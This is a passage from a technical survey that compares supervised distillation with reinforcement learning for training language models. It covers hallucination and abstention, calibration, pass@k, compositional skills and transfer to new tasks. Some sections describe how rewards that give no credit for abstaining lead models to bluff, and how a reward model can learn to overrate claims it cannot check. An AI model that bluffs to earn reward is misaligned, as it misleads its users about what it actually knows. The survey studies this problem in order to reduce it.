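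The students had copied ChatGPT's style closely. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA model also did so 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained student did so 81% of the time. A second sample from ChatGPT was also a list 83% of the time. But the students did not pick up ChatGPT's factual knowledge along with its style. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31.

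| Student | Before training | After broad imitation | After imitation on similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Some of the drop after broad imitation may come from the format. The test counts only exact matches with a reference answer, and the students had learned to write conversational replies. Gudibande and colleagues also suspect that the two styles conflict. The last column shows results after training on just 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of the test. Those examples probably taught the students to retrieve and present facts they already had, since the researchers found that modest fine-tuning adds little knowledge.

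The study supports Schulman's prediction only in part. It shows that raters can mistake a confident style for accuracy, but it did not separate questions the students could answer from those they could not, and it did not train any students with RL.

### What a model does with unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, did make that separation. They asked Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, each trivia question twelve times and used the number of wrong answers to measure how unfamiliar the question was. They then fine-tuned the model on three versions of the same data:

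- In the first, every question had its true answer. The less familiar a test question was, the more often the model gave a wrong answer.
- In the second, the unfamiliar questions had the answer "I don't know". The model answered familiar test questions and increasingly abstained on unfamiliar ones.
- In the third, the same number of "I don't know" labels fell on questions without regard to familiarity. The model abstained about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones.

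The second and third versions contained the same number of abstentions, so the difference in results came from whether those abstentions matched the gaps in the model's own knowledge. A teacher whose gaps have little to do with the student's would produce data like the third version.

In multiple-choice tests, the model's guesses also followed the training data. When the correct answers to all the unfamiliar training questions were B or C, its predictions on unfamiliar test questions moved towards an even split between B and C.

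The researchers also trained models by RL, with a reward of +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. When abstaining also scored −3, the models guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining scored 0, which makes answering the better choice only if the chance of being correct is above 60%, they abstained.

Longer texts are harder to relabel because a good example has to leave out exactly the details that are outside the student's knowledge. RL avoids this relabeling, but the reward model can have gaps in its knowledge too. In experiments with biographies and plot summaries, Kang and colleagues trained one reward model on texts from GPT-3.5 and another on texts from Llama 2, the model on which both reward models were based. The reward model trained on GPT-3.5's texts had learned to give high scores to claims it could not check, and it greatly overrated responses on unfamiliar subjects.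 The one trained on Llama 2's texts avoided this because Llama 2's texts on subjects unfamiliar to it were mostly wrong and so had low scores.

| Training | True facts in biographies | True facts in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 47% | 45% |
| RL, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's texts | 53% | 54% |
| RL, reward model trained on Llama 2's texts | 64% | 80% |

The RL students started from the SFT student, so they had more training than it did. Comparing the two RL rows is more reliable than comparing RL with SFT, because the RL rows differ only in the reward model. Their difference shows that the knowledge mismatch can also affect reward-driven training if the verifier learns from texts whose claims it cannot evaluate.

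### Abstention under SFT and RL

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT with two kinds of reward. The two-way reward gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The three-way reward instead gives 0 for abstaining. The table shows average results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on four sets of factual questions, which it answered without looking anything up. The last column shows the share of attempted questions that the model answered correctly.

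| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| SFT on reference answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 25% |
| SFT, with "I don't know" for unknown questions | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
| SFT on the model's own reasoning, including abstentions | 31.7% | 56.8% | 11.5% | 36% |
| RL, two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
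| RL, three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |

The first SFT row fits Schulman's argument. The reference answers came from the datasets rather than a teacher model, but they have the same effect as a teacher that always knows the answer. The student stopped abstaining and gave many more wrong answers and fewer right ones.

The two-way reward also eliminated abstention, which weakens Goldberg's claim that a student trained by RL will eventually learn to stop making things up. If a group of attempts contains one abstention and one wrong answer, both get −1, so neither has an advantage over the other. Under the three-way reward, an abstention scores higher than a wrong answer but lower than a correct one. The student therefore learns to abstain on questions where its attempts usually fail and to answer where they usually succeed.

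The comparison between the three-way reward and SFT with "I don't know" labels is uneven because the two methods set different thresholds for answering. Wei and colleagues counted a question as unknown only if all 256 of the model's attempts failed. A question that the model got right once in 256 attempts was still labeled with its true answer, although trying to answer it would lose an average of 0.99 points under the three-way reward. SFT therefore trained the model to answer even when its chance of being right was about 0.4%, while the reward favored answering only above 50%. Labels with a 50% cut-off might have narrowed the gap in results.

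Wei and colleagues' overall score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would score 0, higher than every row except the last. If each wrong answer subtracted two points instead of one, always abstaining would also score higher than the last row, though the model in that row was trained with a penalty of only one point.

### When reward pays for bluffing

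Ordinary reward schemes for RL often give no credit for abstaining, and neither do most of the tests that developers use to compare models. Kalai and colleagues note that if a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining at any confidence above zero. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. They therefore want the main benchmarks to stop penalising abstention, and argue that adding a few separate hallucination tests will not be enough.

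Rewards based on human approval have a different weakness. As Schulman acknowledged in his talk, human raters reward what sounds right. In the comments on Goldberg's post, one reader objected that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, had hallucinated less after SFT than after further RL on human preferences. Another reader replied that this held only for the largest version and that the difference was small. The objection is still fair against RL in general, though not against rewards that check facts.

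A reward can also encourage the student to report its confidence honestly. Suppose the student gives an answer along with a confidence q, and the reward includes a penalty of (q − 1)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong. If the student is right with probability p, its average penalty is:

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = (q − p)² + p × (1 − p)

For a given answer, the penalty is lowest when q equals p. A method called RLCR trains models to output a confidence score with each answer. *Teaching AI Models to Say "I'm Not Sure"*, an article from MIT EECS, reports that RLCR reduced calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual success rate, by up to 90% without lowering accuracy. In slides on the method, Damani and Puri report that ordinary RLVR made calibration worse on kinds of task not in the training data.

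### Fitting the examples to the student

The other main reply to Schulman and Goldberg is that a developer can find out what the student knows and build the SFT data around it, as Kang and colleagues did. This works to some extent, but it is much less convenient than copying a teacher's answers. *KARL* (2026) points out that the developer has to test each model extensively and cannot reuse one model's labels for another. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) notes that this kind of fine-tuning can make a model abstain too much or too little. The labels also depend on checking the student's answers, so they contain the same kind of information as a reward.

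Fixed labels can go out of date as training changes the student. *REIN* (2026) avoids this by sampling several responses from the current student and penalising abstention if at least one is correct. The method still allows some guessing, because a single lucky answer is enough to count a question as one the student can answer.

Another way to match the teacher's knowledge to the student's is to use the same model for both. In *AbstentionOPSD* (2026), the teacher is a frozen copy of the student with extra instructions in its prompt about when to abstain. The student learns by on-policy distillation without seeing those instructions. The method needs no reference answers, and *AbstentionOPSD* reports that ten training steps on a single question were enough to change when a reasoning model abstains. Since the student is still copying a teacher, this suggests that copying can teach abstention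 when the two models have the same knowledge.

### Copied reasoning with wrong content

A student that copies long reasoning may also learn its form without its content. *RLKD* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that suggest this. In one, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that a student could reach correct answers by following the pattern of long reasoning even when many of the intermediate steps were wrong. *RLKD* cites another, a study by Chen, Tu and colleagues (2025) of models that reason about images, as evidence that students can reproduce the surface of a teacher's reasoning and still make mistakes at the key steps.

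These findings agree with the experiment in *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, where R1's solutions with wrong final answers were nearly as useful for training as correct ones. The student may still have learned something of value. Habits such as checking a result or trying a second method are part of the form it copies, and it can apply them to whatever it already knows. A fact about a film or a birthday is useful only if the student knows it. Copying may therefore pass on ways of working more easily than knowledge. Wrong steps still matter when someone relies on the reasoning itself, as a doctor might.

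Xu and colleagues blame SFT for the superficial copying. They argue that the teacher chooses one of several possible sub-problems at each step, but the text shows only the one it chose, so SFT trains the student on a single path. More samples for each question would show the teacher's other choices too, so this seems to be a limit of the data more than of the objective.

Their method, RLKD, rewards the student for planning its solution as the teacher did:

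1. A 7-billion-parameter model splits the teacher's and the student's reasoning into steps. Each step has a plan, a sub-problem and an answer.
2. A second model compares the two sequences in order. A step earns 1 point if the plans match, halved if the sub-problems differ and halved again if the answers differ.
3. The comparison stops at the first step where the plans differ.
4. GRPO trains the student on a weighted sum of this score and a reward for the final result.

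For example, if the first steps match completely, the second steps match except for their answers, and the third steps have different plans, the score is 1.5.

The clearest test compares RLKD with GRPO on the same 3,200 problems, starting from a 7-billion-parameter student of R1. The table shows average accuracy over several attempts at each question.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond (science) | MATH-500 |
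|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised distillation from R1 | 52.4% | 50.2% | 93.2% |
| Followed by GRPO | 52.3% | 49.8% | 93.7% |
| Followed by RLKD | 53.6% | 52.8% | 95.1% |

RLKD did better on all three tests, but by only 1.3 to 3 percentage points. Xu and colleagues also trained a model that had not learned from R1, using problems chosen to be unlike the test questions. Its scores rose during training with RLKD and fell with SFT. That comparison is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning structure, because RLKD also rewarded correct results and trained the student on its own text.

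The reward still depends partly on imitation. A student that solves a problem by a different but valid route can lose the structure score at its first step, although it keeps the reward for the result. Even so, Xu and colleagues found that the student's reasoning became more varied during training, and closer to R1's level of variety.

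## Where supervised distillation beats reward-driven training

In RL, a student learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail. SFT on a teacher's solution can still help, because it raises the probability of the teacher's tokens even if the student would almost never have written them.

### When the student almost never succeeds

Suppose a student solves a certain kind of problem once in 10,000 attempts and gets sixteen attempts at each one during RL. The chance that at least one of the sixteen succeeds is 1 − 0.9999¹⁶, or about 0.16%. Out of 1,000 such problems, only one or two would give any positive signal.

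| Student's success rate | Groups of 16 with at least one success |
|---|---|
| 10% | 81% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 0.01% | 0.16% |

Success rates fall quickly as tasks gain steps. A student that gets each of five steps right 16% of the time gets all five right about once in 10,000 attempts. A single teacher solution contains all five steps, and SFT trains the student on each of them.

In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a task on which RL alone failed. The task uses functions that change a string of characters in a fixed way. For example, one turns "kqz" into "k-q-z", and another turns "k-q-z" into "-q-zk". A small model trained on chains of one and two functions had to work out the results of chains of five. With RL alone, the model never produced a correct answer, so it never received a reward.

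The researchers then had the model work through such chains one function at a time, joined its answers into worked examples, and used these for a short round of SFT. After that, RL improved the model steadily, although only 77% of the examples were correct. The examples came from the student itself, so RL had lacked a starting point, not necessarily a stronger teacher. In a second task, writing Python programs that combine three functions, RL alone did find some successes, and the SFT round mainly saved computation. With SFT first, the model reached 55.6% using half the token budget, while RL alone reached 54.3% using all of it.

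### DeepSeek's comparison and later results

*DeepSeek-R1* compares two ways of training the same model, Qwen2.5-32B-Base. One version received more than 10,000 steps of RL on mathematics, programming and science problems, while the other received only SFT on R1's outputs. The table shows percent accuracy on single attempts.

| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
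|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Supervised distillation | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

The RL model scored 60.0% on AIME even when graded on the most common of 64 answers to each problem, which is below the distilled model's score on single attempts. RL still brought the model level with QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Qwen's developers.

DeepSeek had less success with RL on smaller models. In early runs, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful progress on AIME and began to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model did improve with RL, scoring 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version of the same model. DeepSeek's distilled student of that size scored 55.5%, though it started from a newer mathematics model.

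These comparisons leave out the cost of the teacher, which DeepSeek had trained with large-scale RL. They are therefore most useful to a developer who already has access to a strong model. DeepSeek's researchers expected that further advances might still need larger-scale RL on more powerful base models.

Later results are mixed. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) fine-tuned the same 32-billion-parameter base model on R1's answers to just 920 past AIME problems, which clearly beat applying RL to it directly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) likewise concludes that distillation often does better than direct RL for small models. But *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that RL beat distillation on base models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and at 32 billion, where the RL model came from DAPO, a newer recipe.

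Differences in training recipe and data probably explain much of this disagreement. In the same study, an older RL recipe did not give top results at 32 billion parameters, possibly because its questions were too easy. Distillation on two sets of about 1,000 questions did not improve the smallest student, but distillation on a harder set did. DeepSeek trained its distilled students on 800,000 samples. DeepSeek's 47.0% on AIME is best read as the result of one early RL recipe.

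RL has also improved small models after distillation. DeepSeek left this stage out but expected it to help substantially. Qwen's developers later found that it did, although on-policy distillation helped more and used less compute.

### What pass@k measures

Single-attempt accuracy does not show whether training has enabled the student to solve new problems or only made it more reliable on problems it could already solve. Researchers try to separate the two with pass@k. If a student solves a problem with probability p, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and pass@k is the average of this chance over all problems. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how the two measures can conflict.

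| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on problem 1 | 90% | 50% |
| Success rate on problem 2 | 90% | 50% |
| Success rate on problem 3 | 0.3% | 50% |
| Average accuracy | 60.1% | 50% |
| Pass@256 | 84.5% | 100% |

In practice, researchers draw n attempts, with n at least as large as k, and count the number c that are correct. They then estimate pass@k for the problem as

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

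where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts chosen at random are all wrong. With 2 correct attempts out of 256, for example, the estimate of pass@16 is 12%.

### RL and the range of problems a student can solve

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known use of this measure in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL models did better on single attempts, but their base models matched or overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its RL version at k = 128.

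In one experiment, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| RL steps | Training problems, one attempt | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, one attempt | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
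| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the fall in pass@256 on the test problems came after step 150. By then, single-attempt accuracy was still rising quickly on the training problems but only slowly on the test problems. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from training too long on the same 2,000 problems.

On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The RL model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Lucky guesses could inflate such counts, because every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed problems that seemed easy to guess and read the solutions to the hardest that remained. Among those the base model had answered correctly, they could clearly judge six, and five of the six had at least one valid solution. Results were similar on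 the programming tests, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of test cases.

Kim and colleagues explain why RL can make hard problems harder. If all eight attempts at a hard problem fail, only the easier problems in the batch shape the update, which may lower the probability of the hard problem's rare correct solutions. They looked at 18 test problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had solved one to four times in 256 attempts. After RL, the model never solved three of them, and eleven stayed in the one-to-four range.

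By contrast, the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 had a pass@k well above its base model's at every k that Yue and colleagues tried. RL starts from the student's own samples, and most samples that differ greatly from the base model's usual output are nonsense and earn no reward. A teacher's solutions can contain methods the student would almost never try.

### New reasoning patterns or new knowledge

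R1's solutions could have helped that student by showing it better ways to reason, or by teaching it mathematics it did not know. Kim and colleagues tried to pass on only the reasoning:

1. A base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, made 256 attempts at each of 7,500 training problems.
2. The researchers dropped every problem it never solved.
3. A stronger model, QwQ-32B, wrote eight solutions to each remaining problem.
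4. SFT trained the base model on up to four correct ones per problem.

Kim and colleagues compared the reasoning-only student with the base model and with DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student of R1, which had trained on far more varied material. The reasoning-only student's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but its lead over the base model disappeared as the number of attempts per problem grew. R1's student stayed ahead of the base model throughout. On AIME 2025, it solved 70.0% of the problems within 256 attempts, while the base model solved 56.7% and no more within 512. Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation widens the range of problems a student can solve only when it teaches the student new knowledge.

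The results on the hardest problems fit this account. Of the 18 problems that the base model had solved one to four times, the reasoning-only student failed every attempt at seven, while R1's student failed every attempt at two. Copying can therefore narrow the range of problems a student can solve, much as RL does.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of knowledge, however. R1's student also had a different teacher and 800,000 samples, while the reasoning-only student had at most 30,000. The filter is loose, because it counts a problem as within the student's knowledge if the student solves it once in 256 attempts, but the teacher's solution may use a method the student hardly knows. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that separating knowledge from reasoning needs a more rigorous method. Their results more directly support the narrower conclusion that a teacher's solutions to problems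 the student can already solve do little to widen its range. The gap between 70.0% and 56.7% on AIME 2025 is also only four problems.

### Evidence that RL can add skills

Another experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that RL does more than make existing answers more common. When they fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter base model on its own correct solutions, its test accuracy rose only from 62.6% to 63.4%. When they fine-tuned it on correct solutions from its RL-trained version instead, it reached 74.2%, close to the RL model's 74.8%. Both sets contained only correct answers, so RL must have changed something else about the solutions. The researchers could not identify the change, since the RL model's solutions were not noticeably longer and used fewer words such as "wait".

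The length of training may also matter. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a model got wrong before a short RL run and right afterwards. The original model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts, and its average success rate on them was 23.5%. The paper concludes that short RL mainly brings out existing abilities, but that sustained RL can add modest improvements in reasoning if the model has enough room to improve. This can be reconciled with the results of Yue and colleagues, who left open whether much larger RL runs could overtake the base model. In their tests, raising the number of training attempts per problem from 8 to 32 improved pass@k, but not enough to catch up with the base model.

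Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) studied the question in an artificial setting where they knew everything the model had seen in pretraining. The model learned simple rules for rewriting symbols and then trained with a reward only for the final answer. The RL-trained model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Filtered SFT improved quickly at first, then plateaued.

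Several groups have asked whether RL can teach a model to combine skills it already has. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, introduced the string task that Shin and colleagues later used. They first taught a model the individual functions by next-token training, then trained it with RL on chains of two. The model could then handle combinations it had not seen, including longer chains than any in its RL training. Neither next-token training on the same data nor RL on single functions had this effect.

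*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that the result depends on what the student learned before RL. After RL on the same data, a model that had first learned the component skills outperformed its pre-RL version by a margin that grew with k. For a model that had instead trained directly on the combined task, the pre-RL version matched the RL version by k = 32.

*Select and Improve* (2026) reaches a different conclusion from Yuan and colleagues about whether RL can teach combination from scratch. Its models were trained on chains of modular arithmetic problems. RL on chains of three to five problems helped greatly when the earlier SFT data included some chains of two, but not at all when it included only single problems. The two studies may be compatible, because Yuan and colleagues began RL with chains of two, which a student can occasionally solve by chance. A student that starts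 with longer chains may never get a reward, as happened to Shin and colleagues' model.

*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (ICML 2026) also attributes compositional ability to the supervised stage. The base model initially could not use the study's programming language at all, and the ability to combine the language's 119 basic operations emerged during SFT.

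For ordinary mathematics, training on combined problems seems to matter. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that RL on separate skills often brought models above 69% on each, but that they usually failed when a problem needed both. On problems that required a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Composition-RL* (2026) instead used RL on pairs of existing problems joined together, then tested models on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 40.3% after RL on the original problems, and a 30-billion-parameter model reached 78.4%, compared with 58.5%. Since the models could already solve at least 40% of the chains without training on pairs, that training mostly made them more reliable at something they could already do.

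*Primitives and Paths* (2026), an overview of this debate, treats the evidence on combining skills as a reason to reject the view that RL only reweights existing behavior. It also cites Qin and colleagues (2025), who found that RL mainly made models better at carrying out solutions they could already plan. Weak planning limited the models on less familiar problems, a limit called a "coverage wall."

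### Objections to pass@k

Pass@k is an imperfect measure of what a model can learn to do. In a post about their experiments, Yuan and colleagues argue that the pessimistic findings hold only for tasks on which the base model already has a good pass@k. In Yue and colleagues' MATH-500 results, for example, the base model's pass@256 was already 96.2%, so RL could add at most 3.8 points.

Whether a problem counts as solvable also depends on k, the number of attempts allowed. A model with a 1% success rate on a problem has a 92% chance of solving it within 256 attempts, while one with a 0.01% rate has a 2.5% chance. Neither rate is zero, because softmax gives every possible text some probability. If RL raised the success rate from 0.01% to 50%, the model would, under a strict definition, have had the ability before training, but a user would have seen it fail almost every time.

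Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied the structure of models' solutions to a task that required combining given numbers into an expression with a target value. After RL, the models could combine more numbers than they had in training and build expressions with new shapes. Pass@k can miss this kind of generalisation because it measures only whether an attempt succeeded.

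These objections weaken the claim that RL can never take a student beyond its base model. They weaken the comparison between RL and distillation less, because Yue and colleagues measured both the same way, and the distilled student also did better at small k, where the objections matter less.

### Why SFT usually comes before RL

Starting with SFT makes the rewards in RL less sparse. If SFT raises a student's success rate on hard problems from 0.01% to 5%, the chance of at least one success in a group of sixteen attempts rises from 0.16% to 56%. RL can then learn from problems that would otherwise have contributed almost nothing.

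SFT also helps where no reliable verifier exists. *DeepSeek-R1* gives open-ended questions and creative writing as examples. DeepSeek skipped SFT for R1-Zero because its researchers suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit exploration. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, the researchers began with SFT on thousands of more readable examples, then used RL, another round of SFT and more RL.

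Too much SFT can make RL less effective. Suppose a student uses method A 99.9% of the time and method B the other 0.1%, and a new problem needs B. Only 1.6% of groups of sixteen attempts will contain B, so rewards for B are sparse again. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that try to avoid this. Some train more strongly on tokens the student is uncertain about, and others raise the probability of the correct token while keeping the relative probabilities of the alternatives. These methods imitate the teacher somewhat less accurately so that the student has more options to explore.

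*SPEAR* (2026) varied how much SFT a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model received before RL. The model was trained on a teacher's solutions to part of the MATH dataset, then with RL on the rest, using a reward that also drew on the teacher's reasoning. The final result improved as the SFT share rose from zero to about 30%, then gradually declined. The decline could be due to having fewer problems left for RL rather than to harm from SFT.

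A student's score after SFT may also be a poor guide to how well RL will work. In Piskorz and colleagues' puzzle experiments, the students that did best after RL had solved almost none of the harder puzzles before RL. A developer choosing between versions of a student may therefore have to give each a short RL run and compare the results.

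## Transfer to new tasks and loss of old skills

Most of the comparisons so far tested students on the kind of problem they had trained on. Many researchers also think RL is better for the student's other abilities. This view combines the claim that RL-trained students *transfer* better, meaning that training on one task improves them more at others, with the claim that they *forget* less of what they could do before. Comparing test scores from before and after training shows only the net result of both effects, so a study intended to measure transfer can end up largely measuring forgetting.

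### New rules for the same task

The slogan of this debate is the title of a paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model to play a card game, in which it must combine the numbers on four cards into an expression equal to 24, and to follow directions through a city. The prompt states the rules, which the researchers changed between training and testing. In the card game, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In navigation, the model trained on compass directions and was tested on relative ones, such as "slightly left".

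The researchers first used some SFT to teach the model the output format. They then trained it with either more SFT or RL, increasing the compute for each. During RL, the model also received the verifier's response to its earlier answers and could try again. The table shows the success rate under the new rules as a percentage, which for navigation is the share of correct steps.

| Task | Before | After RL | After more SFT |
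|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

RL improved all four scores, by 3 to 11 points, but most of the difference between the methods comes from the drop in scores after SFT. In text navigation, the model initially chose the right step 80.8% of the time under the new rules. SFT lowered this by 79.5 points to 1.3%, while RL raised it by 11 points to 91.8%, a final difference of 90.5 points.

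In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) studied more realistic training by testing over 20 open models that had become good at mathematics. Only some had also improved in other areas. SFT-trained models often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning, while RL-trained models generally got better at those tasks and at other kinds of reasoning. However, the models also differed in training data and budget, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the training objective.

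### Students that ignore the instructions

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the card game with two text models and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. SFT again failed when the rules changed. To find out why, the researchers gave the moves new names in the Sokoban prompt but had the software accept only the old ones. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen student succeeded 93% of the time, close to its 98% on the ordinary task. It could still solve the puzzles, but it had learned to ignore the instructions, which had been identical in every training example.

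The researchers tried two remedies. One was to vary the prompts, for example by assigning four random words to the four moves in each Sokoban example. The other was to include reasoning before each answer. The table shows the Qwen student's success rates as percentages.

| Training | Sokoban, letters for moves | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, face cards count as 5 | Cards, face cards count as 11, 12 and 13 |
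|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 0 | 19 | 23 | 6 |
| The same, varied prompts | 92 | 9 | 71 | 7 |
| SFT on reasoning and answers | 73 | 28 | 90 | 86 |
| The same, varied prompts | 97 | 40 | 93 | 89 |
| RL | 76 | 10 | 80 | 80 |

Lin and colleagues credit varied prompts with resolving the failures that Chu and colleagues reported. The last column, which uses the same rule change as the original study, does not support this. Varied prompts alone raised success there only from 6% to 7%, probably because the student had to calculate with numbers above 10 that were not in its training data. Adding reasoning raised success much more, even with a fixed prompt.

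The comparison with RL is less fair than it looks. The best SFT students copied reasoning from an 8-billion-parameter model that the researchers had first trained with RL on each task. The RL students had only ten steps of SFT before RL began, which they needed because they rarely earned any reward without it. In Sokoban, the reward also depended on matching an expert's move, so an equally good alternative earned almost nothing. The Llama student solved only 43% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles after RL, compared with 99% after SFT on reasoning, so it had little skill to transfer. The study still shows that the performance of SFT students does not have to collapse when the rules change.

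### Stopping too early, and other conditions

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that some studies stopped SFT too soon. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model on a 32-billion-parameter teacher's long, correct solutions to about 20,000 mathematics problems. The table shows percent scores during training, averaged over three runs.

| Training steps | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
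|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 |
| 20 | 68.2 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 |
| 80 (one pass) | 90.6 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 |
| 640 (eight passes) | 95.3 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 |

After one pass, the model was much better at mathematics, slightly better at programming and science, and worse at following instructions. Huan and colleagues reported roughly this pattern for SFT, but Ren and colleagues point out that Huan's training was also short. After eight passes, all four scores were higher than before training. Some of the early drop probably comes from unfinished answers. At step 20, the model wrote an average of about 23,300 tokens per science question, against a limit of 32,768. By the end of training, the average was about 9,000.

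The quality of the solutions also mattered. When the researchers replaced the teacher's solutions with human-written ones of mixed quality, the model's programming score fell to 20.4%, well below its starting point. Researchers studying SFT's weaknesses often use this human-written collection, as Wu, Zhou and colleagues did in their work on the large updates SFT gives to unlikely tokens, so poor examples may explain some of the weakness they found.

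SFT on Countdown, a number game, could even improve performance on ordinary mathematics. Countdown is much like Chu and colleagues' card game, but the training examples included the teacher's long reasoning, with its dead ends and checks. Training on them raised the model's score on MATH-500 from 77.8% to 91.5% and on AIME 2024 from 14.7% to 41.7%. Its instruction-following score fell by about three points.

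Small models gained much less. A 1.7-billion-parameter student trained on the same mathematics solutions as the 14-billion-parameter student fell from 58.9% to 56.2% on MATH-500 and from 14.3% to 9.4% on the science questions. At the end of training, it still wrote about 28,000 tokens per science question, much like the larger student early in training.

Ren and colleagues also trained the 14-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using the same questions, batch size, length limit and number of updates as for SFT. The SFT student scored 66.0% on AIME 2024 and 63.3% on the science questions, while the better of two GRPO versions scored 19.7% and 51.2%. Results on instruction-following and truthfulness were mixed. The SFT student learned from a strong teacher's solutions, while the GRPO student had only a verifier, so the comparison reflects the value of a teacher as much as the difference in objective.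 The researchers also did not match total computation.

### Giving SFT as many attempts as RL

An RL student usually makes several attempts at each question, while an SFT student often sees a single solution. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this difference matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with RL on about 17,000 mathematics questions, with eight attempts per question in each batch. For SFT, they used solutions to the same questions from a larger model, Qwen3-14B, and from the RL-trained student. They tested every model on twelve benchmarks outside mathematics, where the starting model averaged 33.8 and the RL student 43.8.

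| Source of the SFT data | One correct solution per question | As many attempts as RL used |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| RL-trained student | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| Best mixture of the two | 40.1 | 44.4 |

The best mixture took 70% of its solutions from the RL-trained student in the first column and 90% in the second. It scored 0.6 higher than RL when both used about 138,000 attempts. That lead is hard to distinguish from chance because each average has a standard error of about 0.4, each training setting ran once, and the researchers picked the best of several mixtures. On a second base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5. Both results suggest that the best mixture is about as good as RL.

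About 98,600 of the 138,000 attempts had wrong final answers, and SFT trained on them in full. Training on only the 39,600 correct ones gave a result slightly below RL's. When Hou and colleagues replaced about 10,000 wrong attempts with new correct ones, the average hardly changed. This agrees with the earlier results on R1's failed solutions.

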